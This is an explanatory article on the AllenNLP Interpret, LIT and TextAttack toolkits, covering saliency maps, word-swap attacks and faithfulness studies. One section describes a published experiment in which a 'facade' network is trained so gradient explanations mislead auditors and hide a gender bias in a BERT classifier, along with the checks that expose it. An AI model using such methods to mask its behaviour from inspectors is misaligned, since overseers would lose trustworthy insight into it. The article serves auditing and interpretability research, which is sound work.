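# AllenNLP Interpret, LIT and TextAttack: three EMNLP demonstration toolkits for explaining and testing language models

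## EMNLP demo papers and the problems these toolkits addressed

AllenNLP Interpret, the Language Interpretability Tool (LIT) and TextAttack are free software toolkits for examining language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to classify text, answer questions about it or continue it. AllenNLP Interpret explains a model's individual predictions. LIT, from Google, lets people explore a model in a browser. TextAttack searches for small changes to a text that make a model fail. All three appeared at the Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP), AllenNLP Interpret in 2019 and the other two in 2020.

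EMNLP is one of the leading conferences in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies programs for handling human language. SIGDAT, a special interest group of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), organises it every year, according to Stony Brook University's *EMNLP 2026*. Most EMNLP papers report research findings, but the system demonstrations track is for software, from early prototypes to finished products. Authors submit a *demo paper*, a short reviewed paper that presents a working system, and then show the system at the conference. The conference took place in Hong Kong in 2019 and, because of the pandemic, entirely online in 2020.

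### What the track asks for

The EMNLP 2019 demonstration track received 110 submissions, of which 22 were invalid or withdrawn. Three programme committee members reviewed each of the other 88, and the track accepted 44 (Huang and Padó, 2019, *Proceedings of System Demonstrations*). In 2020 it received 91 submissions, 81 of them valid, and accepted 29, again with three reviewers each (Schlangen and Liu, 2020, *Proceedings of Systems Demonstrations*). The two volumes report acceptance rates of 40% and 36%, but the 2019 chairs divided by all submissions and the 2020 chairs only by valid ones. As a share of valid submissions, acceptances fell from 50% to 36%. EMNLP gave its first Best Demo Award in 2019, to AllenNLP Interpret.

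NAACL's 2019 *Call For System Demonstrations* and ACL's 2020 call of the same name give a good idea of the rules authors faced in those years. Both conferences belong to the same association as EMNLP, and NAACL is its North American meeting. EMNLP's 2022 *Call for System Demonstrations* repeats much of the ACL text word for word, so EMNLP's rules in 2020 were probably similar. The table compares these calls with EMNLP's 2025 call.

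| | NAACL 2019 | ACL 2020 | EMNLP 2022 | EMNLP 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page limit, without references | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Video | Required, up to 3 minutes | Optional, about 2 minutes | Required, about 2 minutes | Required, up to 2.5 minutes |
| Link to a live demo or installable package | Recommended (website) | Welcome (website) | Strongly recommended | Required, with rare exceptions |
| Question about the licence | No | No | Yes | Yes |
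| Question about how the authors evaluated the system | No | No | No | Yes |

None of the four calls required public code, though all expressed a special interest in open-source or open-access systems. The 2025 call required a link to a working system, which had previously only been recommended, and warned that the organisers might reject without review any submission that reported no evaluation. *System Demonstrations*, the 2026 call from EMNLP's sister conference ACL, kept both rules.

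Reviewers in the demo track know who the authors are. NAACL told authors in 2019 that reviewers would weigh relevance, contribution, clarity, completeness and novelty, and that the video was mainly to show how complete the system was. ACL in 2020 and EMNLP in 2022 wanted enough detail about the design for reviewers to judge its "validity, quality, and relevance". By 2022 EMNLP also especially welcomed systems for model analysis and interpretation. It stressed that the award was for the best demo, not the best paper, so that someone who had used the system would decide it.

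Acceptance under rules like these is decent evidence that a piece of software exists, runs and looks useful to three people who know the field. The evidence that it runs could still be thin, since a reviewer might have had little more than a screencast to go on. Acceptance is hardly evidence that a toolkit's explanations are correct, which depends on their *faithfulness*, the degree to which they reflect what the model actually computes. A conscientious reviewer could raise faithfulness under "validity", but none of these calls included an instruction to test for it. The user studies that EMNLP asked about in 2025 would not establish faithfulness either, because people can find an explanation helpful even when it misdescribes the model.

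Demo papers also leave little room for tests of faithfulness. *AllenNLP Interpret* (Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019) describes a toolkit with five interpretation methods in six printed pages, including references. Faithfulness tests were a better fit for the main conference, which in 2020 had interpretability and analysis of models as a separate research topic, according to ConfIDent's *EMNLP 2020* (2020).

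### The models of 2019 and 2020

The typical NLP model of the time was a classifier, a program that sorts texts into a few categories. Sentiment classification is the simplest case and will serve as the running example. The model reads a sentence from a film review and decides whether the reviewer liked the film. Tenney, Wexler and colleagues used sentiment analysis in one of their case studies in *The Language Interpretability Tool* (2020). It is also one of the tasks in GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests that TextAttack supports in full.

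Many of these classifiers were versions of BERT, a model that Google released in 2018. Google's researchers first hid words in a very large body of text and trained BERT to fill the gaps, which is called masked language modelling. Anyone could then download the model and *fine-tune* it, which means training it a little further on a much smaller set of labelled examples for one task. A group that wanted to classify sentiment and also find people's names in news stories would usually fine-tune two separate copies.

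The demonstration volumes show how quickly this recipe spread. The 2019 volume has a system that applies BERT to document search. The 2020 volume has Transformers, a software library for models of BERT's general design; AdapterHub, a framework for adapting such models to new tasks; and BERTweet, a BERT-style model for English tweets. Nguyen, Vu and Nguyen reported in the *Proceedings of the 2020 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing* (2020) that BERTweet beat the previous best models at labelling parts of speech, recognising names and classifying text. Researchers still used older designs, though. Wallace and colleagues ran their demonstrations on both BERT and BiDAF, an earlier model that finds the answer to a question in a given passage. LIT handled both classifiers and models that generate text.

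In this period, researchers had the models on their own machines, so the toolkits could give them access to every number inside a model. A classifier's answer is a single label, so it was also easy to check whether the answer was right and whether it had changed. Many chat systems of 2026, by contrast, run only on a company's servers and answer in paragraphs.

### How a classifier handles a sentence

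Most readers would count the sentence "A slow film, but never a dull one" as favourable. BERT first splits it into *tokens*, which are whole words or, for rarer words, pieces of words. It then represents each token as an *embedding*, a list of numbers (768 in the smaller of the two original BERT models). The model learns these numbers in training, and words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings. A series of layers then transforms the embeddings, and the model outputs a score for each label, such as 90% positive and 10% negative.

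The *loss* measures how far that output is from a given label. With the usual loss for classifiers, an output of 90% positive has a loss of about 0.1 if the label is "positive" and about 2.3 if the label is "negative". Training repeatedly adjusts the model to reduce the loss on labelled examples.

Suppose the embedding of "dull" changes very slightly and everything else stays the same. The loss will change a little. The *gradient* is the rate and direction of that change for each number in the embedding. Obtaining it takes little computation, because training a model already requires gradients for the model's internal settings, and the same calculation can continue back to the input.

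A *saliency map* gives each token a score meant to show how much that token mattered to the prediction. A common way to compute the scores is to reduce each token's gradient to a single number. Software typically displays the scores as highlighting, so a user might see "never" and "dull" in dark colour and "film" in pale.

Faithfulness is a practical worry here because such a map may not reflect the model's reasoning. A map that highlights "never" and "dull" looks sensible because a person would have picked the same words. The model may instead have relied on the word "but", after training on many favourable reviews of the form "some fault, but some merit", and the map would not show this. Gradients are also limited because they describe the effect of tiny changes to a list of numbers, whereas replacing "dull" with another word produces a quite different list. The gradient can suggest what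 the replacement would do, but only running the model on the new sentence will confirm it.

Editing the text avoids that difficulty. A *counterfactual example* is an input edited to see how the model's output changes. Replacing "dull" with "lively" turns "A slow film, but never a dull one" into "A slow film, but never a lively one". A reader would now judge the sentence unfavourable, and a good classifier should too. If the model still outputs "positive", it probably fails to account for how "never" affects "lively".

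An *adversarial example* is an input altered so that the model errs although the right answer has not changed. If replacing "film" with "movie" in a review turns the model's answer from "positive" to "negative", the new sentence is adversarial, because no reader would change their mind about the review over that word. Software cannot fully judge whether the right answer has stayed the same, so the definition depends on human judgement. People may disagree when "slow" is replaced with "sluggish" or "boring", and an apparent model error may only reflect a change of meaning.

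### Methods without usable software

By 2019 researchers had published many attacks and many ways to compute saliency maps, but little code that other people could readily use. Wallace and colleagues complained that existing interpretation code was hard to apply to new models and tasks, which put off practitioners and made extra work for researchers. In *TextAttack*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) described the same problem with attacks, each of which had its own code repository.

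An attack written for one model and dataset required text in a certain format and a model with certain inputs and outputs. To use it on a different model, such as their own sentiment classifier, people had to read and rewrite someone else's research code, then start over for the next attack. This was discouraging for anyone with only a few hours to spend on testing.

Methods were at least as hard to compare as to reuse. If one group reports that its attack fools a classifier on 80% of sentences and another reports 60% for a different attack, the gap could come from a better search method, a weaker target model, easier sentences, or a looser rule about which word swaps preserve the meaning. Readers can't tell which without a shared framework that keeps everything except the attack fixed.

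Tenney and colleagues approached the problem somewhat differently, starting with the needs of the person examining a model. Someone who notices a strange prediction wants to see an explanation of it, then check whether the model does badly on similar sentences, then edit the sentence and try again. LIT combines explanations of single predictions, statistics over many examples and tools for generating counterfactuals in one browser window, and is designed to work with models from any machine-learning framework. The AllenNLP Interpret and TextAttack papers explicitly describe scattered code as a problem, while LIT addressed the separation between kinds of analysis as much as between repositories.

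### Why an answer, and what breaks it

The three toolkits address two questions between them, why a model gave a particular answer and what makes it fail. Tenney and colleagues built LIT to help users investigate why a model made a prediction, when it performs poorly, and what happens under a controlled change in the input, which helps with the first two. TextAttack is almost entirely about failure. AllenNLP Interpret is mainly about explanation, but it includes adversarial attacks on the view that the changes a model does or does not react to help explain how it works.

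The questions differ most in how their answers can be checked. Researchers can directly test a claim that a certain word swap fools a classifier by running the altered sentence, looking at the label, and asking a few people whether the meaning survived. They can't directly check a claim about why the model answered as it did, because nobody has an independent list of the model's true reasons to compare with the saliency map. Instead, they have to use indirect tests, such as deleting the highlighted words and seeing whether the prediction changes. An attack can therefore clearly succeed without revealing why the model failed, and a persuasive explanation may be no help in predicting the next mistake.

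### Direct use, citation and shared method

Citations are the usual measure of a toolkit's influence on later work, but they can easily lead to an overestimate, because a paper may cite TextAttack only in a list of earlier software. Some citations reflect real use, and identifying them requires reading the citing papers.

A similar method is even weaker evidence that later work drew on one of these toolkits. Morris and colleagues took the 16 attacks in TextAttack from earlier publications, so a later researcher who swaps synonyms to fool a classifier may have learned the technique from one of those and never used the toolkit. The same is true of gradient-based saliency maps, which were in use well before AllenNLP Interpret.

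*Direct use* means that a study or product runs the toolkit's own code. It is better evidence because somebody chose this software over the alternatives, including writing their own, and because their results then depended on it, including any bugs or odd default settings. Direct use is also fairly easy to verify, since methods sections often name the package and software projects normally list the other software they need to run. But the record is incomplete, because companies seldom publish what they run internally and many people try a tool once without writing about it. A count of known uses is therefore a lower bound on how often people ran the software, and a poor guide to how much depended on it.

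## How AllenNLP Interpret explains single predictions

AllenNLP Interpret is an add-on to AllenNLP, a free library for building NLP models. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, built the library on PyTorch, a general machine-learning framework. Six people at the institute and the University of California, Irvine, developed the add-on. Two of them were undergraduates, according to Murray in *ICS Partnership with AI2 Leads to a New Toolkit*. The committee that gave it the Best Demo Award cited the huge need to understand neural networks better and predicted that "the system is likely to stimulate more research".

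All five of the toolkit's methods start from the gradient of the loss with respect to the token embeddings, so the main engineering problem was obtaining that gradient in the same way for every model in the library.

### From a prediction to a gradient

Computing a loss requires a label. In training, an annotator supplies the label, but someone examining a new sentence may not have one, and wants to know why the model gave its answer whether or not it was right. AllenNLP Interpret therefore uses the model's highest-scoring answer as the label. It runs the model, computes the loss as if that answer were correct, and works backwards from the loss to the embeddings.

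Only the step that turns a prediction into a label differs between kinds of model. For a classifier, this step takes three lines of code. A model that finds names in text makes several predictions per sentence, so the software creates a separate labelled copy for each and explains them one at a time. To read the gradient, the software attaches a small piece of code to the component that converts tokens into embeddings, which every AllenNLP model has. Researchers can build new methods on these two steps. The AllenNLP Interpret tutorial adds one of the saliency methods below in about ten lines of code.

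The usefulness of a saliency map depends a good deal on where the software takes the gradient. Some AllenNLP models split words into pieces and later merge the pieces back into words. For these models, the toolkit at one point took gradients after the merge, at the top of the model, instead of at the embeddings. AllenNLP's *Changelog* describes the resulting saliency maps as "not very informative" and records a fix in November 2020, a year after the paper.

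### Scoring the words

Write xᵢ for the embedding of token i, L for the loss, and gᵢ for the gradient of L with respect to xᵢ. The simplest saliency method, *vanilla gradient*, scores a token by the length of gᵢ as a vector, that is, the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

scoreᵢ = ‖gᵢ‖

In one example, BERT filled a gap in a sentence with "nurse". The map highlighted "her" and "emergency", and Wallace and colleagues concluded that BERT had used both the pronoun and the hospital setting. That is plausible, and relying on the pronoun would reflect a gender stereotype, but the map only suggests it. A better test would be to change "her" to "his" and see whether the prediction changes.

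A tiny invented model shows what gradient length leaves out. Each token's embedding x has two numbers, and the model's weights are w = (1, −2). For each token, the model calculates w·x by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. It then adds these values across the review to get a score s, which it converts to a probability of "positive" using 1/(1 + exp(−s)). The example review is "a dull film".

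| Token | Embedding x | w·x | Gradient length | Share under gradient times embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.17 | 0% |
| dull | (−1, 1) | −3 | 0.17 | 86% |
| film | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.17 | 14% |

The total is −2.5, so the probability of "positive" is 0.076 and the model predicts "negative". With "negative" as the label, the gradient at every token is 0.076 × w, because the same change to any of the three embeddings has the same effect on the sum. Vanilla gradient therefore ranks the three words equally, even though "dull" determined the prediction. Gradient length measures how sensitive the output is to a change in a token, not how much the token contributed to the output.

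Multiplying the gradient by the embedding brings the contribution back in. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, defined the score this way:

aᵢ = |gᵢ·xᵢ| / Σⱼ |gⱼ·xⱼ|

This gives "dull" 3/3.5, or 86% of the weight. The method suits a model that adds up contributions from its inputs, but it can fail where the output levels off. Christopher Potts demonstrates the failure in a 2023 course notebook with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2, the output is 1 but the slope is zero, so gradient times input is also zero, and the method assigns the input no importance even though it fully determined the output.

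*Integrated gradients* deals with this by collecting gradients along a path. The path runs from a baseline x′, an input meant to contain no information, to the real input x. Wallace and colleagues use embeddings of all zeros as the baseline. The standard formula is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ gᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

where gᵢ(·) is the gradient at the point in brackets and the multiplication goes entry by entry. In Potts's example the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in the output. For "a dull film", applying the method to the score credits "dull" with −3 and "film" with 0.5, which add up to the model's −2.5.

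Software approximates the integral by averaging over a number of steps. PAIR warns LIT users in *Learning Interpretability Tool* that more steps take proportionally more time. Wang and colleagues used ten steps and found that other numbers made little difference. The all-zero baseline is a concern that is harder to resolve. No word has that embedding, so the path runs through points that correspond to no text, and the model was not trained to produce sensible outputs there.

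The third method, *SmoothGrad*, adds small random noise εₖ to every embedding, computes the gradient, repeats this m times and averages:

SGᵢ = (1/m) Σₖ gᵢ(x + εₖ)

SmoothGrad is meant for models whose gradients change erratically between neighbouring points. It doesn't help with "a dull film", because all three words still have the same gradient in each noisy copy.

### Changing the words

The toolkit's other two methods edit the input. *HotFlip*, which Ebrahimi and colleagues published in 2018, looks for a replacement word that will change the model's answer. Trying every word in the vocabulary would be slow, so it uses the gradient to estimate how much each replacement v would raise the loss:

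estimated rise = (v − xᵢ)·gᵢ

The software picks the word with the largest estimate, runs the model on the new sentence, and moves on to another token if the answer has not changed. Wang and colleagues followed the toolkit in starting with the token that has the longest gradient. All three tokens tie in "a dull film", so suppose the software starts with "dull" and can replace it with "bright" = (1, −1) or "slow" = (−1, 0.5). The estimated rise in loss is 0.46 for "bright" and 0.08 for "slow". It picks "bright", which raises the score from −2.5 to 3.5 and the probability of "positive" to 0.97. The loss actually rises by about 3.45, so the estimates led to the right word but greatly understated its effect. Real models are far more nonlinear than this one, so the ranking can be wrong too.

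A reader would also judge "a bright film" more favourably, so it is not an adversarial example in the strict sense. The same is true of the paper's own example, in which replacing "anyone" with "inadequate" changed a sentiment model's prediction from positive to negative. As Wallace and colleagues describe it, HotFlip does not check whether a replacement preserves the meaning, so it is better understood as a quick way to find which changes a model is sensitive to. They also added a targeted version, which looks for words that push the model towards a prediction the user has chosen.

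*Input reduction* instead removes words, repeatedly deleting the token with the smallest gradient score until any further deletion would change the answer. With gradient times embedding as the score, "a dull film" loses "a" and then "film", leaving "dull", while the model's confidence in "negative" rises from 92% to 95%. Feng and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2018, found that models often stay very confident when the remaining words make no sense to people, which is why Wallace and colleagues group the method with adversarial attacks.

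AllenNLP Interpret demonstrates input reduction on a model that labels people, organisations and locations. The method shortened one sentence separately for each of its three labels. The word "named" was enough for the person label, "at" for the organisation, and "in downtown" for the location. None of these contains the name itself, so the model had evidently learned to use the surrounding phrase. Running the model on the shortened text can confirm that these words are enough, but not that the model relied on "in downtown" in the full sentence, where the place name may also have been enough.

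### Gradients that mislead on purpose

A year after the toolkit came out, four of its six authors showed that a developer could defeat it. Wang, Tuyls, Wallace and Singh imagined an organisation that has to hand its model to outsiders for inspection and would like to hide how the model works. They trained a small second network, which they called a facade, to have two properties. Its output should be the same for every label, so that it has no say in the answer, and its gradient should be very large at tokens the developer chooses. The training loss was

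−λ Σ aⱼ − H

where the sum runs over the chosen tokens, H measures how evenly the facade spreads its output over the labels, and λ was 1,000. They then added the facade's output to that of an ordinary fine-tuned BERT. The two networks can sit side by side inside each layer, and the result has the same dimensions as the larger version of BERT and runs on its standard code.

The merged model gave the same answer as the original 99% of the time on sentiment classification. The table shows how often the first token of a sentence was the most important.

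| Sentiment model | Vanilla gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.3% | 7.9% | 2.2% |
| With facade | 99.5% | 98.3% | 2.8% |
| With facade, original also retrained | 99.7% | 98.9% | 47.8% |

The retraining in the last row fine-tuned the original model with a penalty on its own gradients, so that the facade's gradients would dominate. The manipulation then worked against integrated gradients on sentiment, but it had little effect on a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, where the figure reached only 5.6%. Question answering was also harder to manipulate, and there the facade made the first token rank highest under vanilla gradient in 49% of cases.

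Integrated gradients still works because it adds up slopes along a whole path. Adding 0.001 × sin(10,000x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.001 but changes its slope by up to 10. A method that reads the slope at one point will mostly measure this ripple, whereas the ups and downs nearly cancel over a whole path. The facade probably works in a broadly similar way, though with far more dimensions in which a ripple can be hidden.

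A facade also distorted the results of the two editing methods, input reduction and HotFlip. When it was aimed at very common words such as "the" and "of", those words made up 61.5% of what input reduction left of a sentiment example, up from 21.7%. HotFlip wasted its first replacements on the same words.

In the most worrying experiment, Wang and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on skewed data so that it would rely on gender when deciding from a biography whether someone was a surgeon or a physician. To disguise this, they reused a facade from the sentiment task. Before the manipulation, vanilla gradient gave pronouns such as "he" and "her" 15% more weight than the average token. Afterwards it gave them 56% less than average, so an inspector would have had little reason to suspect the bias. Integrated gradients still gave the pronouns 54% more weight than average.

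In an audit, a clean gradient map is weak evidence when the developer had both a motive and the opportunity to tamper with the model. Wang and colleagues recommend using several methods that are as different as possible, including ones that don't use gradients. Further fine-tuning might remove a facade, but it would also change the model under inspection, so the auditor couldn't tell what caused a change in the map. In a case like the biographies, a simpler check is to swap "she" for "he" and count how often the predicted profession changes. The facade can't hide the bias from an auditor who does this, because it leaves the model's answers almost intact.

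The experiment shows much less about models from honest developers. A facade has to be built deliberately, and the fact that a model's gradients could be misleading doesn't make it likely that they are. Finding out whether saliency maps are faithful for ordinarily trained models requires tests on those models.

### Who used it

The clearest published case of direct use is a survey experiment by Rahimi and Jain (2022), *Testing the effectiveness of saliency-based explainability in NLP using randomized survey-based experiments*. They ran the toolkit on ten product and restaurant reviews. In five reviews, they highlighted the five words with the highest vanilla gradient scores, and in the rest they highlighted random words outside the top five. They asked 56 people whether the highlighted words strongly suggested the model's answer. People said yes about 80% of the time for the gradient-based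 highlights and about 52% of the time for the random ones.

Rahimi and Jain conclude that people accept explanations too readily. The 52% figure supports this, although ten reviews is a small sample, and a random word in an angry review may well be an angry word. Like other user studies, the survey can't show whether the real highlights were faithful.

A large part of a Princeton University lecture on interpretability in spring 2020 covered the toolkit, and a Spanish-language course, M72109, had students run it in a notebook. *Explaining Relation Classification Models with Semantic Extents* (2023) applied input reduction to find the smallest part of a sentence from which a model still recognises how two things are related, though this is evidence for the method more than for the toolkit.

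In *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers*, Hou and Castanon (2023) cite the toolkit's paper but argue that explanations computed at the embeddings are often confusing or redundant, because information gets muddled as it passes through the layers. They instead take gradients at a later layer and translate them back into tokens with the part of BERT that originally learned to fill in missing words. They report that hiding the words their method picks hurts the model's performance more than hiding the words other methods pick. If they are right, the toolkit's main design decision, to compute everything at the embedding layer, made it easy to apply to many models but somewhat reduced the quality of its saliency maps.

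### The end of AllenNLP and the alternatives

AllenNLP's developers kept adding to the toolkit for about a year and a half after the paper. In December 2020 they let users point the software at the embeddings of models from outside the library. In April 2021 they added influence functions, which estimate which training examples most affected a prediction. The changelog lists no new features for Interpret after that.

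In 2022 the Allen Institute put the whole library into maintenance mode and promised bug fixes only until 16 December. AllenNLP's notice listed replacements for most parts of the library, but none for Interpret and a companion module on fairness: "There is no alternative to it, so we are looking for a dedicated maintainer." The last release, version 2.10.1, came out on 18 October 2022. In November 2026 AllenNLP's page on PyPI, the main catalogue of Python software, still listed that version and the appeal for a maintainer.

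Unmaintained software soon becomes hard to install alongside current packages. This problem already appears in the notebook from the Spanish-language course, where the installation brought in PyTorch 1.9.0 but two related packages on the same machine required 1.11.0.

The claim that there was no alternative was too strong even in 2022. Captum, PyTorch's own interpretability library, computes vanilla gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients for any PyTorch model, and Potts was using it to teach the last two in 2023. Captum is more general than AllenNLP Interpret and so less convenient for text. Its basic saliency method returns a value for every number in the input, and the user has to reduce these to one score per word. ferret fills that gap by wrapping Captum's gradient methods in an interface that accepts plain text, and Inseq, from 2023, does similar work for models that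 generate text. A newer library, Interpreto, serves the same purpose. As of 2026, FOR-sight-ai's *Saliency*, a page of Interpreto's documentation, describes essentially the same procedure that AllenNLP Interpret used in 2019, which is to compute the gradient at the embeddings and then reduce it to one number per token.

These libraries concentrate on scoring inputs. TextAttack has its own versions of HotFlip and input reduction. So by 2022 nearly everything in AllenNLP Interpret was available elsewhere, but not in one package with one interface and a ready-made browser display. Only people whose models were already in AllenNLP's format had no alternative, and that group was bound to shrink with the end of the library.

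### Gradient-guided word choice after HotFlip

HotFlip's estimate is probably the most widely reused idea in the toolkit. HotFlip uses it to search for the word that does the most harm to a prediction, but in AutoPrompt (2020), Shin and colleagues, including Wallace and Singh, used it to search for the words that help most. They wanted a masked language model such as BERT to do a task like sentiment classification without fine-tuning, just by adding a few words to each input. The gradient suggests which words would most reduce the loss for the right answers, and the software then tries the best candidates and keeps what works.

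AutoPrompt and AllenNLP Interpret share a method, but AutoPrompt doesn't use the toolkit directly. Both take the estimate from Ebrahimi and colleagues' paper, which is a year older than AllenNLP Interpret, so AutoPrompt would have been possible without the toolkit. The two projects share some authors, so experience with one probably helped with the other, but they have no further connection. Researchers have since used similar gradient-guided searches to test how well the safety training of chat models holds up.

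## How LIT lets people examine a model in a browser

LIT offers the same kind of explanation as AllenNLP Interpret, which explains one example at a time, but shows it next to the whole dataset. A user who sees something odd in a saliency map can immediately check whether it happens in other examples.

In a typical session, a user loads a sentiment classifier and a few thousand labelled reviews. The top of the page shows the reviews in a table and in a scatter plot that places reviews with similar embeddings close together. Tabs below show predictions, saliency maps and accuracy figures. If the user selects a cluster of points, or all the reviews that the model misclassified as positive, LIT recalculates the accuracy figures for that selection. The user can save the selection as a named *slice*.

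Users can also make new examples by editing a review by hand, or by having LIT swap listed words ("great" for "terrible"), translate the text into another language and back, or run HotFlip. LIT records which original each new example came from. A side-by-side mode shows one model on two texts, such as "A slow film, but never a dull one" and the same sentence with "lively" in place of "dull", or two models on the same text. After retraining a model, a developer can compare the old and new versions to check whether the new one has fixed an old error and whether it has introduced others.

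### Matching the tools to the model

LIT treats a model as a function that takes examples and returns predictions. The user wraps the model in a short piece of Python that includes one description of its inputs and another of its outputs. Tenney and colleagues call these descriptions *specs*, and the dataset has one too. For the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the dataset's spec lists two text fields and a label field with the permitted labels. The model's input spec lists the two text fields, and its output spec lists the class probabilities and names the label field to compare them with.

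Every entry in a spec has a type, and these types determine which tools LIT shows. The accuracy table appears for this model because the specs contain class probabilities and a matching label. The point cloud appears only if the model also returns embeddings. A developer with a new kind of model can define a new type and write a tool for it without changing the rest of the software.

LIT can't access a model's internals by itself. AllenNLP Interpret could take gradients from any AllenNLP model because it could locate the embeddings, whereas a LIT user has to write code that returns the gradients. Integrated gradients requires even more code because it feeds altered embeddings back into the model. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, and also say that LIT is not very useful for monitoring a model during training and that the 2020 interface could handle only about 10,000 examples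 at once.

### Negation, pronouns and a faulty summary

Tenney and colleagues demonstrated LIT on three problems, and the strength of the evidence varies a good deal between them.

To see how well a BERT sentiment classifier handled negation, LIT's developers searched a standard set of film-review sentences for the word "not". The model had classified all 56 matches correctly. The sample is small, however, and a model that misjudges 5% of such sentences would still get all 56 right about 6% of the time. The result also doesn't show whether the model used "not" at all, because other words may have indicated the sentiment.

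They therefore looked more closely at one unfavourable review, "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie." The saliency maps highlighted "not" and "ultimate". Deleting "not" made the prediction strongly positive, and replacing "ultimate" with "worst" made it mildly positive. These edits establish that the model responds sensibly to "not" in this sentence, but only suggest that it handles negation well in general. Deleting "not" from all 56 sentences and counting the changed predictions would have been a better test, and LIT is well suited to it.

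The case on gender bias gives stronger evidence. It tests coreference, the task of working out whom or what a pronoun refers to. Tenney and colleagues used Winogender, a set of sentences that each contain a pronoun and two people, such as a technician and a customer. They used US labour statistics to select occupations in which fewer than 25% of workers are women. When the pronoun referred to the worker, the model resolved male pronouns correctly 83% of the time and female pronouns 37.5%.

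Winogender repeats each sentence with only the pronoun changed, so the gap shows that the model was reacting to gender. Its overall accuracy could easily have hidden this, because the stereotype helps in some sentences and hurts in others. The case doesn't establish where the model learned the association, or how many mistakes it would cause in ordinary text, which often contains other clues.

The last case is much weaker. T5, a Google model that turns one text into another, had summarised a news story with the words "alastair cook was replaces as captain by former captain". LIT showed that the model had given "by" a probability of 28.7% at that point. A similarity search then retrieved the 25 training examples with the closest internal representations. They contained "captain" 34 times, "former" 16 times and "replaced by" three times. Tenney and colleagues took this as a sign that the training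 data had strongly biased the model towards the faulty phrase.

That may be right, but a search for texts similar to a sentence about a cricket captain will find texts about captains whether or not they caused the error. The paper also gives no word counts for other training examples to compare with these. Even so, one of its captions says the retrieved examples "led to an error". To show that, somebody would have to remove them, retrain the model and see whether the phrase disappears.

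### Which saliency methods find a known shortcut

In the negation case, the saliency maps only had to suggest which words to edit. Even so, a map has to highlight the right words, and different methods often highlight different ones. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) used LIT to show four maps of one film-review sentence that contained the name "Eastwood". Gradient length gave the name the highest score. Gradient times embedding gave it the lowest, as did LIME, which hides random sets of words and fits a simple model to the changes in the prediction. Integrated gradients put it in the middle. A developer who suspected the classifier of favouring certain names could not tell from these maps whether it did.

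To find out which methods deserve trust, Bastings and colleagues built models whose reasons they knew. They took two sets of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, and enlarged each by 20% with examples containing invented tokens that determined the label. They used three kinds of shortcut:

- a single token that gives the label away
- a token that does so only when another special token is present
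- a pair of tokens whose order decides the label

They trained one model on the enlarged data and another on the original data, then ran both on texts that all contained the shortcut. The models trained with the shortcut got at least 99.7% right. The others got 50%, as they would have by guessing. The planted tokens therefore had to be what the first group relied on, and a faithful method should rank them at the top. For a shortcut of k tokens, the score for each text was

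precision = (number of planted tokens among the k highest-ranked tokens) / k

The table gives the average over the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, for BERT and for an LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time. The figures for integrated gradients are calculated from the model's raw score for a label, before it is converted to a probability.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
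|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Gradient times embedding | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients, all-zero baseline | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder-token baseline | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.83 | 0.85 |

In the BERT column, gradient length did better than gradient times embedding, the reverse of the result for "a dull film". The invented model in that example simply added up contributions from its words, and BERT is far more complex. Bastings and colleagues suspect that gradients are less noisy in BERT because each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it. The best method takes the length of the gradient, and averaging the gradient's entries instead cut the precision on BERT to around 0.4. For integrated gradients, raising the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference, but changing the baseline made a large one.

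Integrated gradients resisted the manipulation best in Wang and colleagues' experiments, so its poor performance on BERT is another reason to follow their advice and use several methods.

The study is limited because Bastings and colleagues trained each model once, on English texts with two possible labels, and their invented tokens are cruder than most of what a model learns from real language. A high score shows that a method can find a crude shortcut in this kind of model, but it is little evidence that the method would give a fair account of a model that weighs many words against each other.

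### Sequence Salience and long prompts

By 2024 many developers were prompting a large general model with instructions and examples instead of fine-tuning a classifier for each task. These prompts could easily run to hundreds of tokens. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) presented a LIT module for examining them. The user selects part of the model's response, and the module takes the gradient of the loss on the selected tokens with respect to every earlier token. It then sums the scores by word, sentence or paragraph, so that the user sees a few shaded sentences instead of hundreds of shaded fragments. Summing favours long passages, because many unimportant tokens can add up to a high score. The paper notes this risk but reports no major problem in the cases tested.

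The main example is an app that advises diners on a menu. The prompt contains three worked examples, each suggesting a different dish to a customer who dislikes onions and garlic. In the second, the analysis of onion soup correctly notes the onions, but the recommendation reads "You have to try it." In testing, the model replied to a customer who can't eat eggs that a quiche might not be to their taste but was worth trying. Sequence Salience strongly highlighted the analysis of the onion soup, which led the developer to notice the wrong recommendation on the next line. The developer corrected it and ran the test again.

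The map helped here, though it highlighted the sentence before the mistake, and careful proofreading would also have found the mistake. Running the corrected prompt shows whether the bad example caused the error. In a later example from the same paper, a model got an arithmetic problem wrong, and the map spread its weight evenly over earlier answers. After the developer removed some annotations from the prompt, the map concentrated on the relevant numbers, but the model still got the answer wrong.

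Tenney and colleagues concede that most saliency methods "do not causally predict model behavior" but defend them as heuristics for finding the parts of the prompt that probably matter. This defence is fair for LIT, where a user can check a hunch with one edit. If the map highlights the wrong sentence, the user can change it, see no effect and try another. It is worse if the user stops looking because the map seems plausible. The defence doesn't apply when nobody makes the edit, such as when an audit report presents a saliency map as the explanation of a decision.

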